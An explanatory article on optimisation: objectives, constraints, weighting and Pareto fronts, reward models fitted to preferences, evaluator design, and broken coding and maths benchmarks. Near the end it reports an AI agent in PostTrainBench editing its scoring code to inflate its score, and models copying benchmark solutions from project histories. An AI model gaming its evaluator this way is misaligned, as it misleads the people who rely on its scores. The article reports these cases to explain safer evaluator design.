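# Optimisation: how machines search for the best input, and why people still set the objective

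## What an optimisation problem consists of

Optimisation means finding the option in a set that makes some function as large or as small as possible. The options may be trades in a portfolio, the angles of an aircraft's control surfaces, a timetable, or the billions of numbers inside an AI model. The function puts the options on one scale, which, as Rockafellar (2007) explains in *Fundamentals of Optimization*, allows us to compare them.

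Computers do most of the searching today, but people still supply most of the functions. The lecture slides for the standard textbook, Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* (2004), describe the usual arrangement, in which a person says what they want by stating the problem, then lets an algorithm decide on the answer. AI systems have begun to take over parts of this work.

### Inputs, candidates and constraints

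Take a baker who wants better bread and can vary two things, the rising time x in hours and the salt y in grams per 250 g of flour. These are the inputs. A candidate is one particular combination of them, such as two hours and four grams. The search space is the set of all candidates that the baker is willing to consider, say anything from 0 to 10 hours and from 0 to 10 grams. The objective is the function that gives each candidate a number, in this case a taste score:

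f(x, y) = 100 − (x − 3)² − 2(y − 5)²

Neither squared term can be negative, so the highest possible score is 100, which a loaf reaches only when both terms are zero, at three hours of rising and five grams of salt. Rising for an hour more or less than that lowers the score by one point, and a gram more or less of salt lowers it by two. A loaf with no rising time and no salt scores 100 − 9 − 50 = 41.

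The baker doesn't know this formula and can only bake a loaf, taste it and write down a number. This situation is common, and engineers call it black-box optimisation. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the case where one can evaluate f at any candidate but has no other information about it.

Now suppose that the shop opens early and the dough can rise for two hours at most. This is a constraint, a condition that a candidate must meet whatever its score. The recipe (3, 5) would still taste best, but the baker can't use it, and the best recipe left is (2, 5), which scores 99. Boyd and Vandenberghe write the general problem like this:

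minimise f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hᵢ(x) = 0

In their notation, x is the whole list of inputs, f₀ is the objective, and each fᵢ or hᵢ is one constraint. The baker's time limit becomes x − 2 ≤ 0. They call a candidate feasible if it meets every constraint. One of their examples is finding the cheapest healthy diet. The inputs are quantities of different foods, the objective is the total cost, and each constraint sets a minimum amount of one nutrient. A dietician with a fixed budget might instead look for the most nutritious diet within it. The two versions will usually produce different shopping lists, even though both are ways of trying to eat well and cheaply.

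### The best value and the best input

How good can the bread get, and how does one make it? The answer to the first question is a score, and mathematicians write it as max. The answer to the second is a recipe, and they write it as argmax, short for "argument of the maximum", where "argument" is an old word for the input of a function. In the bakery without the time limit:

max f = 100, argmax f = (3, 5)

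Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, calls the highest value the maximum and an input that reaches it a maximiser. A problem has at most one maximum but may have many maximisers. Ties are easy to produce. If the tasters round every score to the nearest ten, and the baker uses only whole hours and whole grams, the maximum is still 100, but eleven recipes reach it instead of only (3, 5).

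An optimisation problem may have no best input. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of minimising 1/x over the positive numbers. As x grows, 1/x gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it, so no input is the best one. A baker who picks from a finite list of recipes will always have at least one best recipe.

### Minimising a loss is the same task

Machine-learning researchers usually minimise a loss where the baker maximises a score. A loss is an objective with its sign reversed. For the bakery it is

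−f(x, y) = (x − 3)² + 2(y − 5)² − 100

and its smallest value is −100, at the same recipe, (3, 5). The reason is short. If no candidate has a larger f than (3, 5), then no candidate has a smaller −f. Osborne therefore treats only maximisation in detail and gets minimisation by multiplying the objective by minus one.

Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change which recipe is best either. If we add 100 to the baker's loss, it becomes the number of points a loaf loses, which is 0 for the best recipe and 59 for the loaf with no rising time and no salt. Any transformation that keeps the candidates in the same order keeps the same winner, and any transformation that reverses the order turns a maximisation into a minimisation. Boyd and Vandenberghe mention that 1/f also reverses the order when f is always positive. It would work for the bakery, where the score never drops below 1 inside the search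 space. So a rising score in one paper and a falling loss in another may describe the same progress.

### Why trying everything fails

The baker could bake every recipe. With whole hours from 0 to 10 and whole grams from 0 to 10, each input has 11 settings, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 recipes. At one loaf a day, baking them all would take about four months. Even if the best possible recipe lay halfway between settings on both inputs, the nearest one tested would score only 0.75 points lower.

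This approach, called grid search, becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The baker might also vary the water, yeast, kneading time and oven temperature. With 11 settings each, five inputs give 161,051 candidates and ten give about 26 billion. Twenty give 11²⁰, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, and a computer scoring a billion candidates every second would need about 21,000 years to score them all. Twenty inputs is still few compared with the billions in a large neural network.

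A cleverer rule for choosing candidates can't get round this without some knowledge of the function. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves this by imagining an opponent who answers every test as unhelpfully as possible. The proof rescales each of n inputs to run from 0 to 1. It assumes that the score changes by at most L points when every input moves across its full range, and by at most a proportionate amount for smaller moves. Cutting each input's range into p slices divides the search space into pⁿ boxes. The opponent reports the same score at every test. After fewer than pⁿ tests, at least one box is untested, and a function that fits all the reports can have a peak L/2p points above the reported score in the middle of that box. To guarantee a result within ε points of the best, a search therefore needs at least (L/2ε)ⁿ tests.

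With L = 100 and ε = 5, that is 10ⁿ tests, or a hundred for two inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. Nesterov's corollary is that if we know nothing more than this about the function, no method does better in the worst case than a uniform grid.

Real objectives are usually easier to optimise than those Nesterov's opponent constructs. The taste score is a single smooth hill, and a baker who suspects this can do far better than a grid search. To see why, it helps to distinguish two kinds of "best". A local maximiser is a candidate that is at least as good as everything within some distance of it, and a global maximiser is at least as good as everything in the search space. On a landscape with several hills, each hilltop is a local maximiser, but most are not global maximisers.

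On the baker's landscape, a recipe that is the best in its neighbourhood is also the best overall. Suppose that recipe A were the best in its neighbourhood but some distant recipe B scored higher. Because the taste score curves downward everywhere, the scores along the straight path from A to B never dip below the straight line joining A's score to B's. That line rises from the first step, so some recipe right next to A must beat A, which contradicts the assumption. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove the same result for losses that curve upward everywhere, which they call convex. On such problems, a search that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck at a point that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

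Most problems don't come with this guarantee. Boyd and Vandenberghe answer "generally, no" when asked whether one can solve an optimisation problem, and add that an approximate solution is often good enough. Methods that find the global best in a non-convex problem can take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Searching only for a local best is feasible for very large problems, including training neural networks, but doesn't show how far the result falls short of the global best.

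### What somebody has to supply

Before a search can start, somebody has to provide an objective, measurement software and a search procedure.

In the bakery, the objective is the taste score. Someone decided to count taste but not cost or shelf life. That decision also includes the search space and the constraints, which determine which recipes can be considered.

Measurement software is the code that runs or inspects a candidate and returns its score. Bread is measured mostly without software, using an oven, tasters, score cards and perhaps a spreadsheet to average the scores. When the candidates are computer programs or neural networks, code can do all the measuring. The objective and its measurement are easy to confuse, but the measurement can be wrong even when the objective is well defined, as when a taster has a cold.

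The search procedure is the rule that picks the next candidate. A baker, for example, might add a gram of salt to the best recipe so far, keep the change if the loaf improves, and otherwise try something else.

Golovin and colleagues describe Vizier, a Google service that supplies only the search procedure. In each round, the user's program requests a candidate from Vizier, runs it, and reports the score. The user sets the range of each input, chooses whether to maximise or minimise the score, and evaluates the candidates on their own machines. Google Cloud, which sells a version of the service, warns customers that it "does not run trials for you". By 2024, according to *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024), Vizier had tuned more than 70 million objectives across Google, all of them supplied from outside the system.

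Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues (2017) at Google ran a real version of the bakery. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* describes how they used Vizier to improve a chocolate chip cookie recipe over 144 experiments in Pittsburgh and California. The researchers chose the ingredients, took the first ranges from recipes on the internet and wrote the rating scales. Vizier proposed recipes, and volunteers ate the cookies and filled in forms. In California, the company's food service insisted on the right to edit or veto the proposals before baking, so people shared control of the search as well.

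The limits that people set visibly affected the outcome. The California recipe that Vizier's statistical model rated highest contained 90 g of sugar, the minimum allowed, and 259 g of chocolate chips, just under the maximum of 260 g. The true optimum may well have been outside those limits. (A third limit, the minimum for baking soda, came from a spreadsheet error.) The objective also differed slightly between the two places. The best-rated Pittsburgh cookie contained a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne pepper, twice as much as the best-rated Californian one, though different baking methods and a different setting for the tasting may explain part of that.

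### Searches inside other searches

One search can contain another. The baker could fix a rising time, find the best amount of salt for it, record the score, and then repeat this for other rising times. The inner search finds y = 5 every time, so the outer search only has to maximise a function of one input, 100 − (x − 3)², which peaks at x = 3. Nesting the searches doesn't change the answer, because both use the same taste score.

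In machine learning the levels usually have different objectives. A training run adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, in small steps guided by the gradient (a list of slopes showing how fast the loss changes with each weight). Engineers often run an outer search over settings such as the number of layers or the size of each step. Testing one candidate in this outer search requires an entire training run, and the candidate's score typically comes from held-out data, which are examples not used in training.

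A third search can contain both of these, with versions of the training code as its candidates. Fortune (2026) reports on such a system, autoresearch, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent repeatedly improve a piece of code. An agent is a language model that works with tools over many steps. Karpathy claimed that the method would extend to "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". This assumes an objective and a workable way to measure it, and somebody has to supply both.

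| Search | One candidate | Typical objective | Who usually states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | a set of weights | low error on the training data | the author of the training code |
| Tuning | number of layers, step size | good score on held-out data | the engineer who sets up the tuning |
| Changing the code | a version of the training code | good score after a training run | the person who instructs the agent |

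The answer to "Who set the objective?" can therefore differ from row to row, so anyone assessing a claim about an AI system has to ask the question for each row. Suppose an agent editing the training code replaces the loss with one it designed, and the trained network improves. The agent set the objective of the training run, but a person chose the score used to judge whether the agent's edit was an improvement. A company could truthfully announce that its AI had written its own objective, and a critic could truthfully reply that a human had written it, because they would be referring to different rows of the table.

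## Turning a goal into an objective

A search needs a number to compare options, but people usually start with a goal in words. Suppose a company wants a better app for identifying plants from photographs. "Better" could mean identifying more plants correctly, answering sooner, using less battery or never calling a poisonous berry edible. Someone has to decide which of these matter, decide how to measure each, combine the measurements into a score and set the conditions that every version must meet.

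### From words to quantities

Social scientists have long had to find ways to measure ideas such as democracy and media bias. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who evaluate AI systems should borrow their method of deciding what to measure before deciding how to measure it. The paper's example is a team that wants to know how much demeaning text a language model produces. The team first picks the social groups it will consider and defines "demeaning". It then lists patterns of language that fit the definition, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and decides to add up how often each pattern occurs. Finally, it chooses who or what will do the counting.

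Separating the two steps lets more people take part. Users, policymakers and members of the groups concerned can argue about a written definition, but would struggle to object to a choice that exists only in code. A colleague who reads the list of patterns might notice that it leaves out common slurs.

Even measuring accuracy involves choices of this kind. The plant company has to decide which photographs to test on, and whether naming the right genus but the wrong species counts as a mistake. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, imagines a team that tests its cat-recognition app mostly on pictures of adult cats, then finds that users upload far more kittens than expected. The team's accuracy figure was correct for its test pictures, but those pictures didn't represent the ones users uploaded.

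### What Google asks of AlphaEvolve customers

In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs and a search builds on the ones that score well. Google Cloud's instructions, *Quantify the optimization target*, start with three questions the customer must settle beforehand: what the score represents, how to compute it, and where the computation runs. AlphaEvolve can't work on a problem if a person has to judge every candidate.

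Above all, the objective must be a single score that rises whenever the solution gets better. This is hard to achieve because "better" means better at meeting the goal, and nobody has a second formula for the goal to check the score against. If the plant company scores programs by accuracy alone, a new version that recognises two more daisies but mistakes one poisonous berry for an edible one will score higher. The company can test its score on cases where it already knows which program is better, but it can't prove that the score will be right in all other cases.

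A score should also register small improvements. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a program that plays a game in a tournament. Many candidates will win the same number of matches, which leaves the search with nothing to choose between them, so the customer adds a tie-breaker:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

The fraction can't exceed 1, so as long as the weight w is below 1, an extra win always counts for more than any number of extra points. With w = 5, extra points can outweigh a win. A program with three wins and 90% of the points would score 7.5, while one with four wins and 60% of the points would score 7.

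Google Cloud tells customers to make correctness a hard gate, so that a wrong or infeasible candidate receives a failing score however fast or cheap it is. It calls this the main defence against gaming the metric. However, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit. A program that passes four tests out of five should get 0.8, so that the search can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

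The two pieces of advice can conflict. Suppose the score is the percentage of tests passed minus half the running time in milliseconds. A correct program that takes 80 milliseconds scores 60, while a broken one that passes four tests out of five in 10 milliseconds scores 75. A customer can avoid this by ranking the broken programs among themselves and giving every correct program a bonus large enough to put even the slowest correct program above the best broken one.

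### The weights decide the winner

Suppose the plant company has two correct programs to choose from. Program A names 95% of the test photographs correctly and takes 120 milliseconds for each. Program B names 90% and takes 40 milliseconds. The company combines the two aims in a weighted sum:

score = accuracy points − w × milliseconds

The weight w is the number of accuracy points the company would give up to save one millisecond. At w = 0.05, A wins 89 to 88. At w = 0.1, B wins 86 to 83. They tie at w = 0.0625, where the penalty for A's 80 extra milliseconds equals its five extra points of accuracy.

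Measuring the accuracy and speed of A and B cannot determine the right w, even with more test photographs and a better clock. Evidence about w has to come from elsewhere, such as how many users give up while waiting and how many leave after a wrong answer. Even then, someone has to decide that the company's goal is to keep users.

Rescaling the quantities doesn't settle the choice of weight either. It keeps a quantity with large numbers from swamping one with small numbers, and Google Cloud recommends dividing each metric by its value for the initial program. But equal weights after rescaling are not neutral, since they amount to w = 0.79 if A was the initial program and w = 2.25 if B was. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (Jakob and Blume, 2014) uses another common method, which turns the worst value of each quantity into 0 and the best into 1. With only A and B to compare,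 each program gets a 1 and a 0, so equal weights produce a tie. B therefore wins under the first two scales and ties under the third, though nobody has discussed what a millisecond is worth.

Dividing accuracy by time would remove w, but Google Cloud advises against ratios because they react too strongly to small changes in the denominator. A program that named only 10% of plants correctly but took one millisecond would score 10, compared with 2.25 for B.

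### Setting a limit instead

The company could instead set a limit on the running time and maximise accuracy within it. Ng recommends this for accuracy and speed, which he finds unnatural to combine in one formula. He compares three programs, with 90% accuracy in 80 milliseconds, 92% in 95 and 95% in 1,500. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, the 92% program is the best choice. His example of a formula to avoid, accuracy minus half the running time, would select the 90% program if accuracy is measured in percentage points and time in milliseconds.

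When there are more concerns, Ng sets a limit on all but one. For a speaker that wakes up when it hears its name, he suggests making missed calls as rare as possible while allowing at most one false alarm every 24 hours.

People can discuss limits in familiar units, and Jakob and Blume expect experts to find them easier to estimate than weights, which are more abstract. But the choice of limit determines the winner, just as the choice of weights does. If the plant company allows 100 milliseconds, only B qualifies, and if it allows 150, A wins. A limit also rules out programs that miss it only slightly. At 100 milliseconds, a program with 99% accuracy that takes 101 milliseconds loses to B. If the company insists on 30 milliseconds, no program qualifies.

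### Keeping the choice open with a Pareto front

It is also possible to search first and choose later. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto front, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Suppose the plant company finds two more programs, C and D:

| Program | Accuracy | Time | Score at w = 0.05 | Score at w = 0.0625 | Score at w = 0.1 |
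|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 120 ms | 89 | 87.5 | 83 |
| B | 90% | 40 ms | 88 | 87.5 | 86 |
| C | 88% | 60 ms | 85 | 84.25 | 82 |
| D | 92% | 85 ms | 87.75 | 86.7 | 83.5 |

B is both faster and more accurate than C, so the company can drop C without discussing weights. A, B and D form the front.

D never wins the weighted sum. A beats it whenever w is below about 0.086, and B beats it whenever w is above about 0.044, so at least one of them beats it at every weight. Yet with a limit of 100 milliseconds, D is the best program available. Weighted sums miss options like D wherever the front bends inwards, which Jakob and Blume call a serious drawback. Setting limits avoids this problem.

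The drawback may matter little in practice. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) compares the methods on the design of a beam fixed at one end, where using less material makes the beam bend more. With 20 designs per method, the weighted sum gave an irregular picture of the front, while limits gave more evenly spaced designs. But on a standard measure of how much a front covers, the weighted sum scored within about half a percent of the two versions with limits (0.4629, compared with 0.4644 and 0.4652).

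Mapping a front takes more computation as the number of aims grows. Jakob and Blume calculate that if five designs are enough to sketch the front for two aims, the same detail for five aims takes 5⁴ = 625 designs, each of which may need minutes of simulation. The front also becomes less informative. If the quantities are unrelated, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two aims, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten, so with ten aims almost every candidate is on the front. This is why Google Cloud tells AlphaEvolve customers to limit themselves to three to five metrics. The system can maintain a front across them, but Google Cloud suggests starting with a single score, which is easier to understand and debug.

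Somebody also has to choose a solution from a front. Jakob and Blume consider that an advantage for a new problem, where people don't yet know what is achievable. They prefer weights for a task that recurs all day, such as assigning jobs to computers, because nobody is there to choose. *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (2021) gives the same advice. To set the weights, Jakob and Blume suggest searching for a front on a representative task and finding the region that people want. In their scheduling example, this gave a ratio of 3 to 4 between the weights for job time and job cost. The software can then repeat the same compromise without anyone having to choose.

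First attempts at an objective are often wrong. Ng tells teams to pick a metric in less than a week and to change it if it ranks one program above another that they think is better. In his example, the more accurate of two cat-recognition programs occasionally lets pornographic images through. The team prefers the less accurate one, so it should change the metric to match that judgement by adding a heavy penalty for letting such images through.

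### When nobody can write a formula

People can often say which of two things they prefer but can't explain why precisely enough to write a formula. For these cases, Google Cloud recommends generating pairs of candidates, having an expert pick the better one in each pair, and fitting a statistical model to the choices. The fitted model then serves as the score.

The plant company could use this method to find w. It would show a product manager many pairs of programs, each with an accuracy and a running time, and record which program the manager chose from each pair. Suppose the best fit adds 0.4 to the score for each accuracy point and subtracts 0.02 for each millisecond. Dividing 0.02 by 0.4 gives w = 0.05, so A beats B. This is one manager's exchange rate between time and accuracy, and another manager's might be different.

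The usual model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, introduces it by giving each item i a hidden strength pᵢ, which is always positive. The probability that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Since scores are easier to work with if they can also be negative, one writes each strength as e to the power of a score r. The formula then becomes

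P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(rⱼ − rᵢ))

An item's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each item has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. In the manager's case, A leads B by 0.4 × 5 − 0.02 × 80 = 0.4, so the manager would choose A about 60% of the time.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If tasters prefer one loaf to another in 73 tastings out of 100, the best estimate of the gap between their scores is about 1. Adding ten to every loaf's score would not change the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

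Reward models for language models use the same idea. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers show people a question with two answers and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to produce one number instead of text, to give the preferred answer the higher score. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common objective for this training comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the person's choice. If the preferred answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training will raise its score relative to the other answer's.

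A reward model, unlike a list of scores for loaves, can score answers that no person has compared. Developers use it as the objective when they train the language model that writes the answers, so one search produces the objective for another. But people only compare answers to the same question, so a score of 5 for a poem and 3 for tax advice doesn't show that the poem is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

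### What people still decide

With a reward model, nobody has to choose w, but people still choose who compares the answers, what to ask them and which answers to show them.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, and 40% prefer Y. The Bradley–Terry model fits this by scoring X 0.41 higher than Y. If developers then train a language model only to maximise this score, it will produce X every time, including for the 40% who prefer Y. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling comparisons can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests against each other that nobody has openly chosen. The rule depends on which people a company recruits to compare the answers.

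*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven openly available reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but they tended to favour the same groups. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. The study doesn't establish what caused this, and it seems unlikely that any developer intended it.

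The wording of the task matters too, because people may choose one answer when asked which is more helpful and another when asked which is more accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and may reward an answer for being long or for sounding confident when it is wrong. Wallach and colleagues recommend written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, followed by a pilot study to find where annotators disagree.

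People can't express a preference for an answer they never see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious or secular responses to a question about grief. They also had 21 language models answer the same questions. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers were so similar that they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This matters because developers usually use such models to generate the answers that people compare. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the standard way, the set contained one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Instructing the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. Another language model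 classified the answers and agreed with the researchers' own labels in 80 to 91% of cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but classification errors can't explain such a wide gap.

Developers also choose which language model to turn into the reward model, and that choice affects the scores even when the comparisons are identical. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same data with the same settings. The models then scored every possible one-word reply to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about love and relationships higher. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close this gap. In a further test with a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained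 after that many comparisons.

### How well fitted scores match what people want

Reward models do well when one answer is plainly better. Elle reports accuracies above 95% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. The models do worse when both answers are good and the right choice depends on who is asking.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of this kind. Each question came with a list of what a particular user wanted from the answer, and a language model wrote one answer that met these wishes and one that avoided them. Human checkers rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy and helpfulness, but on the user's personal criteria they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best model tested picked the answer that met the user's wishes 75.94% of the time, compared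 with 50% for guessing.

Part of the shortfall comes from missing information. The main test didn't give the reward models the user's history, because ordinary reward models have not learned to use it and did worse when they received it. But none of the five methods designed for personal preferences that Ma and colleagues adapted to the test scored above 68%. The 76% may also overstate how well reward models identify what a user wants. The checkers rated the unsuitable answers slightly lower for general quality too, so a model could sometimes pick the right answer by judging general quality alone.

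## Building the measurement software and catching false gains

Once the plant company has chosen an objective, somebody has to write the code that computes it. Suppose the objective is the share of test photographs that a program names correctly. The code has to run the program on each photograph, compare its answer with the right one and count the matches. If the code compares names letter by letter, it will mark "common daisy" wrong when the answer key says "Common Daisy", and a program that capitalises its answers will score higher than an equally accurate one that doesn't. That error is in the measurement code. The objective itself can also be flawed, even if the code computes it perfectly, as when the company forgets to penalise calling a poisonous berry edible. The company has to check both, because fixing one doesn't fix the other.

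According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, AlphaEvolve customers write this code, called the evaluator, themselves because the right way to measure a solution depends on the business. Google supplies the language models, a database of candidate programs and the software that assembles prompts. AlphaEvolve never runs the evaluator and receives only the scores.

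### Four ways to compute a score

Google Cloud lists four methods and expects almost every customer to use at least one of them.

A direct calculation applies a formula to the candidate's output. If a program plans delivery routes, for example, the evaluator can add up the kilometres. This takes little computation and is exact, but the total will be wrong if the map is inaccurate.

A performance test measures a property of the candidate program itself, such as its running time or memory use. The evaluator first checks that the program gives correct answers, then times it on the kind of hardware that will run it in practice. Timings vary, so Google Cloud recommends doing some warm-up runs and then taking the best time from several runs. The best time is a sensible choice because other software on the machine can slow a program down but rarely speeds it up.

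A simulation replaces something slow or expensive with a model of it, or replays recorded conditions. The delivery company could replay last month's orders instead of sending out vans. The search will exploit whatever the simulation leaves out. If the model omits traffic, the winning plan may send every van through the city centre at rush hour.

Held-out data are suited to testing candidates that learn from examples. The score is misleading if the training and held-out photographs overlap, for instance because a user uploaded a picture of the same daisy twice.

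Many customers steer the search with a method that needs few resources, then confirm the best candidates with a more demanding one. Google Cloud advises against letting a language model grade candidates during the search, because this grading is slow, noisy and easy to game.

### Running the evaluator thousands of times

A search may call the evaluator thousands of times, so the order of the tests matters. Google Cloud suggests three tiers. The evaluator first checks that the code runs and follows security rules, then checks that its answers are correct, and finally measures how well it performs. A program that fails the first tier gets a score such as −10,000, and the search ignores it.

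Suppose a full evaluation takes ten minutes, roughly the longest that Google Cloud recommends. A thousand candidates would take almost seven days. If a five-second check rejects 800 of them first, the whole job takes about 35 hours. But a quick check can reject good candidates. If the plant company tries each program on 50 photographs and drops any that names fewer than 45 correctly, it will reject a program with a true accuracy of 95% about 4% of the time.

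Google Cloud also wants the same candidate to get the same score every time. Simulations often use random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. Using the same seed reproduces the same sequence, so every delivery plan is tested on the same twenty simulated days. Otherwise, two identical plans could get different scores because one was tested on easier days.

A plan can still score well by luck when the seed is fixed. It may suit those twenty days unusually well, and rerunning it with the same seed won't reveal this because the score will be the same. The company has to test the winning plan with new seeds to find out whether its score was luck.

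The evaluator also has to be out of the candidate's reach. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train small language models to do well on a test. In an early version, one agent edited the scoring code to inflate its score. A safer evaluator runs the candidate in a separate process that can't read the answers or change the scoring code, then computes the score from the candidate's output.

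Scores leak information about the answers even when the answer key is secure. For example, a program that can submit answers to a quiz of 100 true-or-false questions as often as it likes can change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After at most 101 submissions it has every answer, without having learned anything about the subject. The data for the final check should therefore play no part in the search.

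### Benchmarks with broken tests

An evaluator can be wrong before anyone tries to exploit it. In 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI audited three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Specialists had built them, and many people had relied on them.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a fault, changes the code and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests, which come from the project's own repair of the fault. OpenAI had already cleaned the benchmark once, in 2024, when engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people on each, and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

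OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the benchmark, covering the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details that the description didn't require. One test looks for a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one project had repaired three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

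The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only the 138 problems most likely to have broken tests. The 82 flawed problems it found mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. If no model could honestly pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

Some passes were misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included information memorised from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks. Broken tests therefore lowered the scores while memorisation raised them, and the total score doesn't show the size of either effect.

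OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed those 286 and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate may be low, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

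The best model passed 587 of those 731 tasks, or 80.3%. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The model may also have copied some solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

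Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of all four difficulty levels had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the results. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. The 42% applies to the whole benchmark, whereas OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had struggled with.

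How much an error matters depends on what the score is for. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, notes that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. A search only needs the ranking to be right, but someone who wants to know whether a model can do research mathematics needs an accurate score.

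Anyone building an evaluator can check for such errors before the search starts. Correct solutions written by several different people should all pass, and this check would have exposed the test that required an unannounced function name. A deliberately incomplete solution and a program that does nothing should both fail.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

A sound evaluator can still produce a false gain if its scores are noisy and the search keeps the highest one. Suppose the plant company tests 100 versions of its program that all have a true accuracy of 90%, each on a fresh sample of 1,000 photographs. Some samples are easier than others by chance, so the scores vary with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and about two-thirds of them fall within a point of 90%.

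But the company picks the highest of 100 scores. About one test in a hundred gives a score more than 2.3 points too high, so the highest of 100 is normally too high by about that much. The exact average error is 2.5 points, so the company will see about 92.5% and believe it has found an improvement.

The false gain grows with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Average lead of the highest score, with noise of one point |
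|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 points |

Testing the winner again on new photographs removes the gain. Its first score was high because of luck, which doesn't carry over to new photographs, so its average score on the new test is 90%. Testing it on the same photographs would repeat the lucky score.

Averaging repeated tests also helps. If the company tests every version 25 times, the noise falls to a fifth of a point and the false lead to half a point, but this takes 2,500 tests. Testing only the winner takes just 25 more tests and measures its accuracy to within about a fifth of a point. However, if the company retests its ten best versions and again keeps the highest score, that score will again be partly luck, so the company has to test the winner again after making its final choice.

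### Goodhart's law

A search can select for errors that come from noise or from any other gap between the score and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that patterns in past data tend to break down once somebody relies on them to control the outcome. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

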